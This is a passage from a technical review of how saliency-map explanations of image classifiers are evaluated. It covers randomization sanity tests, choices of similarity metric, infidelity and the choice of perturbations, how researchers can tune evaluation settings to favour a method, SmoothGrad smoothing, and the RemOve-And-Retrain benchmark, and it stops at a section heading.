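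Adebayo and colleagues agree about the signed correlation in their main study, so the remaining dispute is about how to display the scores. Sundararajan and Taly recommend showing positive and negative scores separately. In their maps of the digit 8, parts of the digit switched from positive to negative as the network became random. They concede that nobody knows how well viewers interpret such differences. They also say they have not shown that Integrated Gradients is trustworthy, only that the workshop paper had not shown it to be untrustworthy.

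### Similarity measures that disagree

The result can also depend on how the experimenter measures similarity. The table compares SplitLRP with three other methods when *Hidden Monotonicity* randomized the top layers of VGG-16. Lower values mean the map changed more. SplitLRP has ranges because the study tested four versions of it.

| | Rank correlation | HOG | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.45–0.56 |
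| DeepLIFT | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Gradient times input | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

By SSIM, SplitLRP's maps changed more than those of the other three methods. By rank correlation, they did not change at all. For a small window of two maps A and B, SSIM is

(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where μ is the average score in the window, σ² is the variance, σ_AB is the covariance between the maps, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If B is simply A with every score doubled, each factor is about 4/5 and SSIM is about 0.64, but the rank correlation is 1. SplitLRP's lower SSIM may therefore reflect only a change in brightness or contrast. Someone who wants to know which pixels mattered most would get the same answer from both networks, so the rank correlation is the better guide here and SplitLRP fails. *Hidden Monotonicity*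 attributes this to the method's non-negative weights, which fits the proof by Sixt and colleagues that products of non-negative matrices lose information about the class.

SSIM can also miss a real change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested networks that locate and label several objects in a photograph. When they randomized one of these networks, Faster R-CNN, its Guided Backpropagation maps turned into a checkerboard. The center of the pattern moved across the image, but SSIM stayed fairly high because the grids looked alike.

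The formula also explains why noisy maps score so well. Two unrelated maps have an average covariance of zero, which brings the second factor close to zero. Binder and colleagues prove that no map with a non-negative covariance can have a lower expected SSIM. Ranking methods by SSIM therefore favors noisy maps, such as the gradient maps of deep networks.

Results from Yeh and colleagues suggest that passing a randomization test can mean little for such maps. On ImageNet, slight changes to the pixels could alter a gradient times input map nearly as much as replacing it with an unrelated one. A map this unstable would probably change a lot after almost any change to the weights. Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the tests only to detect whether randomization affects a map, not to rank the methods that pass.

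### Images with a single object

The digit is the only object in an MNIST image. Yona and Greenfeld point out that a random network might represent the image well enough for a correct map to highlight the digit, as it would for a trained network. The two maps would then be similar because of the task, regardless of the saliency method. The task is a confounder because it affects both what the trained network learns and which images the experimenter uses for the maps.

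Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the correct map for a trained network should look different from the map for a random one. They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each MNIST image, then trained one network to identify what had been added, if anything, and another to identify the digit. Both networks were 99 percent accurate. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and both maps looked different from a random network's.

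They also joined pairs of small ImageNet photographs and trained a ResNet-18 to name the object from one group of five classes and ignore the object from another. For an espresso next to a baboon, the Guided Backpropagation map of the trained network highlighted only the espresso. The maps highlighted both objects when the network had random weights or had not yet been trained on the pairs.

Yona and Greenfeld gave example maps but no similarity scores, so we can't tell how consistent the effect was. Still, the examples show that training can change Guided Backpropagation maps in a sensible way.

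Yona and Greenfeld never randomized the higher layers alone, so their results do not show that the maps depend on those layers. A network that never has to recognize baboons can learn to filter them out in its lower layers, which Guided Backpropagation does respond to. A network trained on all of ImageNet needs features for both objects. In such a network, Nie and colleagues found that switching to a different class hardly changed the maps.

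Yona and Greenfeld propose averaging the effect of randomization over several tasks. This is reasonable for deciding whether to reject a method altogether, but a hospital with one classifier needs to know how the method behaves on its own task. They also warn that the requirement may be too weak to distinguish between methods, since the gradient and Guided Backpropagation both pass on their tasks.

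The network's architecture also affects the results. Padmanabhan and colleagues scored four methods by eye on how much their maps for 15 photographs changed after randomization. All four scored 7 on the detector EfficientDet-D0, but Guided Backpropagation scored only 1 on Faster R-CNN. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the results depend more on the detector than on the method. But EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so Guided Backpropagation is just the ordinary gradient there, and its high score doesn't show that its altered rule passes the test. The paper also has no clear standard for passing. Every method passes according to the text, but Faster R-CNN fails according to the captions.

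### What randomization leaves intact

Binder and colleagues argue that some similarity between the maps from the trained and randomized networks is legitimate because the cascade randomizes the top layers first. Until it reaches the lower layers, they process the image as they did before. The network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the part that keeps its trained weights and g is the randomized part above it. If φ(x) does not depend on a pixel, neither does g(φ(x)), so a faithful map must give that pixel a score of zero before and after randomization.

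For example, suppose randomization changes a model's output from 3x₁ + x₂ to −2x₁ + 5x₂, and the image has a third pixel that the lower layers ignore. The gradient maps (3, 1, 0) and (−2, 5, 0) are both correct. Their rank correlation is −0.5 when signs are kept and +0.5 when absolute values are used. As the number of ignored pixels grows, the correlation between absolute values approaches 1.

Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to remain important. Suppose one unit passes up a value of 10 and another a value of 1, and the next layer multiplies each by a random weight from the same normal distribution with mean zero. The first unit's contribution is larger in absolute value about 94 percent of the time. Binder and colleagues prove a similar result for groups of units.

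In some networks, skip connections are a further source of similarity because they carry signals around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have remained similar too. This is good evidence against the version of the test that randomizes one layer at a time. It matters less for the cascade, which also randomizes the layer that computes the class scores.

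It is unclear how much similarity these arguments justify. Binder and colleagues illustrate them with LRP maps of VGG-16, in which a lake and a lawn remain unimportant after randomization. But LRP is one of the methods in dispute, and most of these researchers helped invent it, so the maps are not independent evidence of what the random network responds to.

The square-patch optimum of Yeh and colleagues is a better reference because it comes directly from the effects of hiding patches. In their randomization test, it changed much more than the gradient-based maps did when signs were ignored. Sampling error may explain some of the gap, but the comparison suggests that much of the similarity between the gradient-based maps before and after randomization was not legitimate.

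The argument also cannot explain why Guided Backpropagation maps hardly change with the class in a fully trained network, where nobody has randomized anything.

Binder and colleagues suggest either comparing only the pixels to which the lower layers respond or excluding the part of a map that comes through skip connections. Sundararajan and Taly's correlation over the nonblack pixels is a simple version of the first repair. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that both repairs are hard to define for every architecture. They also suggest that randomizing from the bottom up might work better, because it removes the strongly activated features that otherwise persist. Another solution is to compare two trained networks that use different evidence, as Yona and Greenfeld did with shapes and digits. This is closer to what the hospital wants to do with its original and retrained classifiers.

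### Why Guided Backpropagation predicts well and still fails

Three studies found that Guided Backpropagation does well when the evaluator alters the image instead of the network. Binder and colleagues tested three networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing the 30 highest-scoring patches of each photograph with blurred copies. Blurring the patches chosen by Guided Backpropagation lowered the network's output more than blurring those chosen by the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. When Yeh and colleagues blacked out squares, Guided Backpropagation had an infidelity of 0.15, against 0.25 for the gradient. *Hidden Monotonicity* replaced pixels with the average color and scored how fast the output fell, where higher is better. On a ResNet-18, Guided Backpropagation scored 1.76, Integrated Gradients 1.23 and a random map 1.07.

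The three studies used different fills, so the result is unlikely to be an artifact of any one fill. But none of the studies included an edge detector, which would have shown how much of the lead requires information about the network. Edges matter especially in the experiment by Binder and colleagues, because blurring a patch removes its fine detail but barely changes flat areas.

The infidelity of 0.25 is for gradient times input, which had mixed results in the randomization tests. The plain gradient clearly passed those tests, but it also lost in the comparison by Binder and colleagues, so there is still a conflict.

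A method can have low infidelity and still fail a randomization test. Suppose a photograph shows a dog in front of a wall. Hiding the dog lowers the "dog" score by 6, and hiding the wall has no effect. A map that outlines the dog gives the two regions scores of (1, 0), and after rescaling it predicts both drops exactly, so its infidelity is zero. If the higher layers are then randomized, hiding the dog might lower the score by 1 and hiding the wall might raise it by 3, while the map stays at (1, 0). Even with the best rescaling, the map's infidelity for the random network is 4.5, only slightly better than the 5 of a map of zeros. The map matched the trained network only because that network happened to rely on the dog.

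Infidelity measures how well a map predicts the behavior of one network. The randomization test measures whether the map changes when the network changes, without checking either map against the behavior of its network. Low infidelity is therefore better evidence that a particular map is accurate for the chosen perturbations, while a failed randomization test is better evidence that the method would miss a difference between two networks.

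The two kinds of test should agree more often on photographs with several objects. Suppose the picture also contains a cat, and that hiding the dog lowers the "dog" score by 6 while hiding the cat raises it by 1, with the effects reversed for the "cat" score. A method that ignores the class outlines both animals equally for either label. If the evaluator hides the dog, the cat and the wall one at a time, this map's infidelity is at best 8.2, compared with 12.3 for a map of zeros.

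Suppose the map has to explain the "dog" score minus the "cat" score. Hiding the dog lowers this difference by 7, and hiding the cat raises it by 7. A map that scores both animals equally then does no better than a map of zeros, no matter how we rescale it. Guided Backpropagation may therefore be a reasonable way to find the main object in a photograph that the network classifies correctly, but not to explain why the network chose one label over another.

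## Does choosing the perturbations make evaluation fair?

Infidelity can't be computed until the evaluator chooses the perturbations. Its supporters see this as an advantage, because the evaluator has to state what a map should predict and then hold every method to the same test. Critics reply that the evaluator can often determine which method wins by choosing the perturbations. For the comparison to be fair, the evaluator must justify the choice by the map's purpose and make it before seeing any scores.

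### What a map claims

Suppose a map gives four features the scores 12, 3, 2 and 1. One reader might conclude that removing the first feature alone would lower the output by 12. Another might conclude that the output depends on the top two features, or that those two are enough to produce it. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the map doesn't determine which reading is right. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate. Singh, Cyras and colleagues (2025), in *Correct Explanations and How to Define Them*, call an explanation sound if the model behaves as the explanation describes. Checking this requires first deciding what the explanation describes.

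Shanklin and colleagues prove that the choice of reading can reverse a ranking. Their example is a model with four on-off features and an output of 20 when all four are on. Switching off features 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They score three maps by three criteria:

- Infidelity, with one randomly chosen feature switched off at a time.
- Sufficiency, the drop in output when only the map's top two features stay on. A small drop is good.
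- Comprehensiveness, the drop in output when the top two features are switched off. A large drop is good.

| Map | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B: (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each criterion ranks a different map first, and all three describe the model correctly. Feature 1 matters most while the other features are on, but features 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1.

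In this example, an evaluator using infidelity alone could rank any of the three maps first by choosing which features to switch off, provided nobody rescales the maps. Map A ranks first when the evaluator switches off one feature at a time. If the evaluator always switches off features 2 and 3 together, the output falls by 15. Maps A, B and C predict drops of 5, 7 and 5, so B ranks first. If the evaluator always switches off features 3 and 4 together, the output falls by 19. The maps predict drops of 3, 4 and 7, so C ranks first. The model is contrived, so the example proves that such reversals are possible but not that they are common.

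### Comparisons, assessment and aggregation

Shanklin and colleagues break every faithfulness criterion into three choices. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the evaluator runs the model. The assessment is a rule for scoring the model's response to each one, and the aggregation combines those scores into a single number. For an explanation e,

Faith(e) = 𝒜[ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν

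where ν is the distribution of comparisons ω, ℓ is the assessment and 𝒜 is the aggregation. They express eight published criteria in this form, including these five:

| Criterion | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random perturbations of the input | Squared gap between predicted and actual drop | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of features set to a baseline | Actual drop, paired with the group's total score | Correlation |
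| Comprehensiveness | The input without its top-ranked features | Drop in output | Average |
| Sufficiency | The top-ranked features alone | Drop in output | Average |
| Insertion | A blurred image with top-ranked pixels restored | Output | Average |

Infidelity also has an advantage that doesn't depend on who picks the perturbations. It tests every map on the same altered images, measuring how well each map predicts the network's response to them. In the bottom three rows of the table, the map determines which features the evaluator alters, so two maps are tested on different images. A map can then score worse because its ranking happened to produce an image that the network handles badly.

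Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons why the criteria disagree. Researchers might hold rival views of what faithfulness is, they might share one view but make it precise in different ways for different uses, or they might all be measuring the same quantity with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues defend the second. All eight criteria check a claim about the model against the model's outputs, so they share a standard of accuracy, but they attribute different claims to the explanation. More precise measurement would not make the criteria agree, because each defines a different quantity. Faithfulness is incompletely specified in that the general requirement leaves open which claim to attribute to the explanation, which altered inputs bear on that claim, and how strictly it must hold.

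The argument is convincing for these criteria, but they agree partly because of how they were selected. The framework includes only criteria based on the outputs of a fixed model. Shanklin and colleagues mention the rival view that a faithful map must reflect the network's internal computation, but none of the eight criteria is based on it. The framework also excludes randomization tests, since they change the model. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion accordingly.

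### No map is best everywhere

The best score depends on the size of the change, as the earlier example of f(x) = x² at x = 3 showed. The gradient, 6, is accurate for small changes but predicts twice the actual drop when x goes to zero. A score of 3 predicts that large drop exactly but predicts about half of a small one.

Han and colleagues generalize this in a no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose we explain the model by approximating it with a simple function, such as a linear one, and let d be the lowest worst-case error that any such function can achieve over all inputs. However accurate the explanation is in one neighborhood of the image, its largest error is at least d in some other neighborhood. This is because the explanation must be off by at least d at some input, and we can choose a neighborhood that contains that input.

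Han and colleagues conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation without naming a neighborhood. This supports stating the perturbations, but the theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because the input where the explanation fails may be an image that nobody would show the network. The theorem rules out a map that is best everywhere, but one map could still be best for every perturbation that a hospital cares about. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) similarly finds that common local explanations are uninformative if the user can assume little or nothing about the model, and become informative if the user knows that the model is simple or robust.

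### Picking the winner

A map optimized for a measure scores best on that measure by construction. When Yeh and colleagues tested maps of MNIST digits with square patches, their square-patch optimum had an infidelity of 0.46 and SHAP had 1.20. When they switched to the perturbations that define Shapley values, SHAP had the lowest infidelity. They rightly describe the first result as expected and the second as a sanity check. Someone who wants to know what hiding a patch would do has good reason to use the square-patch optimum, but its low score is not evidence that it is better for other purposes.

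An evaluator can also favor a method less visibly, by adjusting settings that look like technicalities. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, treated this as an attack on the evaluation. They used deletion curves rather than infidelity, and varied the number of pixels removed at a time (three batch sizes), the fill (Gaussian noise, uniform noise or blur), and whether the map was normalized. All 18 combinations were built from common choices in the literature. On MNIST, just replacing uniform noise with blur moved LRP from last to first among three methods.

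They then searched for settings that favored each method in turn. The table shows the results for PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays. Lower scores are better.

| Settings chosen to favor | LRP | Gradient | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method (starting settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Gradient | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

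Each method wins here when the settings favor it, although the gradient and SHAP beat each other by only about 0.4. On ImageNet, however, the gradient stayed ahead whichever method the researchers tried to favor. Across all four datasets, they tried eight times to put a method ahead that had not led under the starting settings, and succeeded three times. The choice of settings can therefore decide a close comparison but doesn't always overturn a clear lead.

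*Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) also warns of unintentional manipulation. A researcher who tries several reasonable settings and keeps the one that seems to work best can produce the same bias without meaning to. *FRInGe* chose its method's settings to maximize a combination of insertion, deletion and infidelity scores, using some of the images on which it later reported results. The paper discloses this and warns readers not to treat the results as a held-out test. It also points to a possible bias against its own method. A rival that builds its maps from increasingly blurred copies of the image scored best on insertion and deletion, perhaps because those tests also used blurred images.

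### One name for very different tests

In 2019, Yeh and colleagues measured infidelity by blacking out squares 10 to 30 pixels wide, which cover between 0.2 and 1.8 percent of a 224 by 224 photograph. *FRInGe*, from May 2026, also reports infidelity, but it used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. Yeh and colleagues meant the measure for "significant" perturbations. When they measured sensitivity, they used changes of up to 0.1 per pixel value to represent insignificant ones. Nearly all the noise in *FRInGe* is smaller than that, and its appendix lists infidelity under local robustness.

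With such small noise, the measure may hardly test the maps. On a ResNet-50, seven of the eleven methods in *FRInGe* have an infidelity between 0.147 and 0.165, with a margin of error of about 0.05. Most of these methods spread their scores over some 150,000 input values, and multiplying tiny scores by tiny noise predicts almost no change in output. The infidelity is then roughly the square of the actual change, which is the same for every method. If this explains the similar results, a map of zeros would have scored about as well as the leading methods, but the paper doesn't include one.

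Rescaling matters as much as the perturbation. Unlike Yeh and colleagues, *FRInGe* scored the maps without rescaling them. A variant of Integrated Gradients that follows curved paths had a much worse infidelity than ordinary Integrated Gradients (5,430 against 0.232), but it did better on both insertion (0.527 against 0.481) and deletion (0.159 against 0.226). The variant may give pixels scores on a much larger scale, which would worsen its infidelity without changing the pixel order that insertion and deletion depend on.

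Even the 2019 paper by Yeh and colleagues used two versions of the measure, with noisy baselines for local attributions and square patches for global ones, so the local and global scores come from different tests.

### Black squares and unfamiliar images

Hiding patches brings back the out-of-distribution problem, though it should be milder than in a deletion curve. Wickstrøm and colleagues place the danger mainly after most of the image has been removed, and hiding a single patch never removes that much.

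A map can still earn a low infidelity by predicting how the squares themselves change the network's output. Suppose a black square on the wall behind a dog looks like a television and lowers the "dog" score by 1. A map that gives this part of the wall a score of 1 predicts the drop correctly, although the wall contributed nothing to the classification of the original photograph. The map is then faithful as a prediction of what hiding patches does, but misleading as an account of what the network relied on.

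Gentler perturbations, such as the faint noise in *FRInGe*, keep the image similar to the images the network was trained on, but they don't hide the evidence. An evaluator who needs to hide it can repeat the test with a different fill for the hidden pixels. If the ranking of the maps changes, the network's response to the fill is probably part of the reason.

### A denied loan

Shanklin and colleagues use credit denials to show how a setting can narrow these choices. In the United States, a lender that turns down an applicant must state the principal reasons, which must accurately describe the factors it considered. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed that the lender compare the applicant with the profile of an approved applicant, use Shapley values to divide the difference in predicted risk among factors such as credit history, and name the factors with the largest shares.

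Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for notices with a fixed number of reasons, this procedure ranks them exactly as a faithfulness criterion would. The criterion replaces random groups of the applicant's factors with the approved profile's values and records how much the risk drops for each group. It then computes the correlation, across groups, between that drop and the fraction of the named factors that were in the group.

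The setting justifies choosing a reference profile close to the approval threshold, because the lender has to explain in the notice why it denied the application instead of approving it. The official interpretation of the regulation gives the example of a comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The notice is also meant to show applicants where they fell short, and a comparison with someone who passed easily does this poorly. The bank's procedure allows a reference near the threshold, but its illustration uses a much more favorable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

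There is no settled way to treat factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 evenly, giving 2 to each of the combined factors, so a notice with two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either of the combined factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed ones. If the lender had the wrong figure for the applicant's credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

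Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone does not always work. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any credit. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave the treatment of interactions undecided, and they do not try to justify the assessment or the aggregation. So a purpose can rule out some choices without determining all of them. Similar reasoning would favor comparing a scan that a network labels malignant with one it barely clears rather than with a black image.

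### What to fix before the test

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose limiting manipulation by ranking the methods under every reasonable setting and averaging the ranks. With three methods, the average runs from 0 for one that always comes first to 0.67 for one that always comes last. LRP averaged 0.29, SHAP 0.31 and the gradient 0.41, although the gradient had led on three of the four datasets under the starting settings. The ranks varied so much between settings that these gaps are uncertain. Someone also has to decide which settings are reasonable, and Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a bad decision could leave more room for manipulation.

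Averaging works best across settings that test the same claim, such as different numbers of pixels removed at a time, and is harder to defend when the settings test different claims. An average over large patches and faint noise would measure neither the effect of removing a region nor the score's response to a slight change.

Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and ask researchers to report the ones behind each map, such as the reference and what it means for a feature to be absent. The test needs a record of its own. Before calculating infidelity, an evaluator should fix and write down:

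- what the map is supposed to show, and who will use it
- the output to explain, whether a class score, a probability or the difference between two class scores
- the shape, size, fill and frequency of the perturbations, the scale of the pixel values, and why these perturbations suit the purpose
- whether the maps are local or global, and whether to rescale them
- the number of images and of perturbations per image, which was 1,000 for Yeh and colleagues and 50 for *FRInGe*
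- which images to use for tuning, kept separate from the test images

Evaluators should report the infidelity of a map of zeros and, where they can calculate it, of the optimal map, so that readers can see how much room there was for improvement. They should also report results for a second kind of perturbation, chosen in advance, that no competing method was built or tuned to predict. If the ranking changes between the two kinds, they should publish both rankings and say which one fits the map's intended use.

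## Does smoothing make a map more or less faithful?

A smoothed map describes how the model behaves on average around an image rather than at the image itself. Yeh and colleagues argue that modest smoothing makes maps both steadier and more faithful. Critics reply that a smoothed map is faithful to a smoother function than the classifier the user asked about. Yeh and colleagues raised this worry themselves, noting that if the model really is sensitive to small changes, steadier maps could be less faithful. Both sides have proofs and experiments to support them, largely because they define faithfulness differently.

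### The gradient of a noise-averaged model

Averaging gradients over random noise ε gives the gradient of a blurred classifier, f̄:

f̄(x) = E[f(x + ε)]
∇f̄(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)]

The second line moves the derivative inside the average. A ReLU network has no gradient on the borders between its linear pieces, but the step is still valid because random noise almost never lands exactly on a border. The critics are therefore correct that a SmoothGrad map made from enough copies is the gradient of f̄, a surrogate for the classifier.

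The same map also describes the original classifier. For Gaussian noise with variance σ², a standard result called Stein's identity gives

E[ε f(x + ε)] = σ²E[∇f(x + ε)]

If an evaluator measures infidelity by adding this noise to the image, then I = −ε. The attribution with the lowest infidelity is Φ* = E[IIᵀ]⁻¹E[IΔ]. Here E[IIᵀ] is σ² times the identity matrix, and E[IΔ] equals the left side of Stein's identity. Φ* is therefore E[∇f(x + ε)], the SmoothGrad map, so no other attribution better predicts how the original model responds to noise of that strength.

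For example, the function f(x) = sin(5x) + 0.1 sin(50x) is a slow wave with a ripple a tenth as high. At x = 0, the wave and the ripple each contribute 5 to the gradient, because the ripple oscillates ten times as fast. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies a wave of frequency ω by exp(−σ²ω²/2), so as σ increases, the ripple disappears long before the slow wave does. The table shows the smoothed gradient at x = 0 and the rise in output it predicts for a small step and a larger one.

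| Noise σ | Smoothed gradient | Rise for a step of 0.001 | Rise for a step of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 0.0100 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 8.0 | 0.0080 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0044 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| Actual rise | | 0.0100 | 0.38 |

The plain gradient's prediction is right for the small step but far too high for the larger one. With noise of 0.1, the prediction for the larger step is close, but the prediction for the small step is less than half the true value. With noise of 0.5, both predictions are far too low because of over-smoothing, in which the noise averages away the slow wave as well.

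Over-smoothing would also explain why infidelity eventually rose as Yeh and colleagues increased the smoothing radius on MNIST. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, their largest radius, 2.0, puts three quarters of the noisy values outside that range. The map then mostly averages the network's responses to inputs that look nothing like digits.

The best amount of smoothing therefore depends on the perturbations whose effects the map should predict. If the perturbations are Gaussian, Gaussian smoothing works best when it has the same strength as they do. Tuning the noise until the map looks clean, as Smilkov and colleagues did, does not guarantee finding that strength.

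### When to explain the averaged model

Some systems average a network's outputs over noisy copies of each image because this makes their predictions harder to attack. In these systems, the averaged model is the classifier, and Yeh and colleagues point out that its gradient is a SmoothGrad map. The plain gradient of the underlying network, rather than the SmoothGrad map, would then explain the wrong function. The map matches the system's gradient exactly only if it uses the same noise and the same output as the system. For example, a system that averages probabilities needs a map that averages the gradients of probabilities.

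The averaged model can also be a sensible choice for an ordinary classifier if the noise resembles variation the user wants to ignore. For example, two scans of the same patient differ slightly because of scanner noise. A map averaged over that noise shows what drives the classifier's score across repeated scans, which is probably what a radiologist wants to know.

An auditor may prefer a map without smoothing. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognize one hospital's scans from a faint pattern left by its scanner. If the noise added for smoothing is much stronger than this pattern, the classifier may stop responding to the pattern, and the smoothed map would hide the fault the auditor is looking for.

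The surrogate may also be a worse classifier than the original. A network that labels the clean image correctly may mislabel many of the noisy copies, and the map then includes gradients from those mistakes. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) warns that rules of thumb for choosing the noise produce surrogates of unknown performance. SmoothGrad users can easily check this by recording the network's accuracy on the noisy copies.

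### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, found that SmoothGrad made gradient maps worse. Their benchmark, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), has four steps:

1. Train a network and make a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the pixels in each image with the average color.
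3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy means that the map ranked informative pixels higher.

The retraining is meant to solve the out-of-distribution problem of ordinary deletion tests. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7 percent to 0.5 percent. A network trained on such images reached 63.5 percent. Most of the drop therefore came from the images' unfamiliar appearance, not from missing information.

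They also checked the benchmark on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the uninformative features at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly when they removed the top-ranked features, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75 percent of the features were gone and only the informative ones remained.

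The main experiments covered 18 methods and three datasets: ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each combination of method, dataset and removal rate, and made each smoothed map from 15 noisy copies of the image. The table shows percent accuracy after retraining. With unaltered images, accuracy was 66.7% for Birdsnap and 84.5% for Food 101.

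| Ranking | Birdsnap, 50% removed | Birdsnap, 90% removed | Food 101, 50% removed | Food 101, 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 51.1 | 38.1 | 75.8 | 68.4 |
| Edge detector | 56.3 | 44.3 | 78.9 | 69.6 |
| Gradient | 58.3 | 56.1 | 83.1 | 78.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.3 | 65.0 | 84.0 | 83.1 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 33.0 | 12.4 | 64.8 | 8.3 |

The gradient did worse than a random ranking, and SmoothGrad did worse still. Removing 90 percent of the pixels in SmoothGrad's order hardly reduced accuracy. Squared SmoothGrad, which averages squared derivatives, did far better than random. It also beat the random ranking on ImageNet, where removing 90 percent of the pixels left accuracy at 11.1 percent with Squared SmoothGrad's ranking and 63.5 percent with the random one.

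SmoothGrad's effect depended on the method. After 90 percent removal on Birdsnap, it worsened the result for Integrated Gradients from 60.3 to 64.5 percent but improved the result for Guided Backpropagation from 59.8 to 47.7 percent.

### Why squaring changes the result

Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels from the most positive score to the most negative, so removing the top 90 percent leaves the pixels with the most negative scores, which can be highly informative. In a reverse test, they kept only the top 10 percent and retrained. Accuracy on Birdsnap was then 64.6 percent with SmoothGrad, 57.5 percent with the gradient, 55.3 percent with squared SmoothGrad and 37.2 percent with a random ranking.

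SmoothGrad came last when the researchers removed its top pixels and first among these four when they kept them. A new network can classify the birds almost as well from either its top tenth or its bottom tenth of pixels as from whole photographs. The strongest positive and negative scores probably lie close together on the same bird, so either set shows enough of it. Hooker and colleagues consider the reverse test weak at telling methods apart because its scores fall in a narrow range, but on Birdsnap the range was wide. Together, the two tests suggest that SmoothGrad finds informative pixels, but that ranking pixels by signed score puts some of them at the top and others at the bottom.

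Ignoring the signs explains only part of squared SmoothGrad's success. When Hooker and colleagues squared a single gradient map without averaging, it did only slightly better than random. The rest of the gain depends on what the average of squares measures. If g is a pixel's derivative in a random noisy copy, then

E[g²] = (E[g])² + Var(g)

The first term is the square of the SmoothGrad score. The second is the variance, which measures how much the derivative fluctuates from copy to copy. A pixel whose derivative alternates between +3 and −3 gets 0 from SmoothGrad and 9 from the squared version. A pixel with a steady derivative of 1 gets 1 from both, so the two methods rank these pixels in opposite orders.

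VarGrad, which uses only the variance of the gradients, did about as well as squared SmoothGrad. With VarGrad, accuracy after 90 percent of pixels were removed was 9.2 percent on Birdsnap and 15.7 percent on Food 101. Squared SmoothGrad therefore succeeds mostly because of the fluctuation that ordinary SmoothGrad averages away, so its success does not support the claim that the gradient of the averaged model is more faithful.

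The difference is easy to miss in other studies. Hooker and colleagues note that the public SmoothGrad code defaulted to the squared version, which the original paper did not describe.

### A benchmark that rewards blurry maps

ROAR measures the accuracy of a new network rather than the one whose maps the researchers are testing. The new network may learn to use evidence that the original ignored. If several parts of an image carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. Srinivas and Fleuret add that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as clues. Rong and colleagues later measured this leak.

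Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another bias relevant to smoothing. They blurred finished saliency maps with a small Gaussian filter, without using the image or the network again. A theorem called the data processing inequality implies that this cannot add information about the network. Yet blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons across nine kinds of map, three datasets and three removal rates. It also improved 78 of 81 results on ROAD, the variant that fills holes less visibly. These counts don't measure the size of the changes, some of which were small.

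The shape of the removed area explains much of this. Song and colleagues removed half of each photograph in CUB-200, another collection of bird photographs. A retrained network was 71 percent accurate when they removed scattered random pixels, but 28 percent accurate when they removed a single random rectangle. Neither method used any information about a model, but a rectangle can remove the bird itself, while scattered missing pixels still have neighbors that carry similar information.

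After 90 percent removal, the random rectangle left accuracy at 5 percent, lower than squared SmoothGrad did on Birdsnap. This shows that a very low ROAR score need not reflect anything about the model, though not that the rectangle is better, because the datasets and training differ. Hooker and colleagues observed that squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove scattered pixels, so the bias probably accounts for part of the gap.

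*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) provides similar evidence from a different method. Its maps did slightly worse than Grad-CAM's on ROAR with CIFAR-10 images, but smoothing them made the results similar.

### Distance from the original gradient

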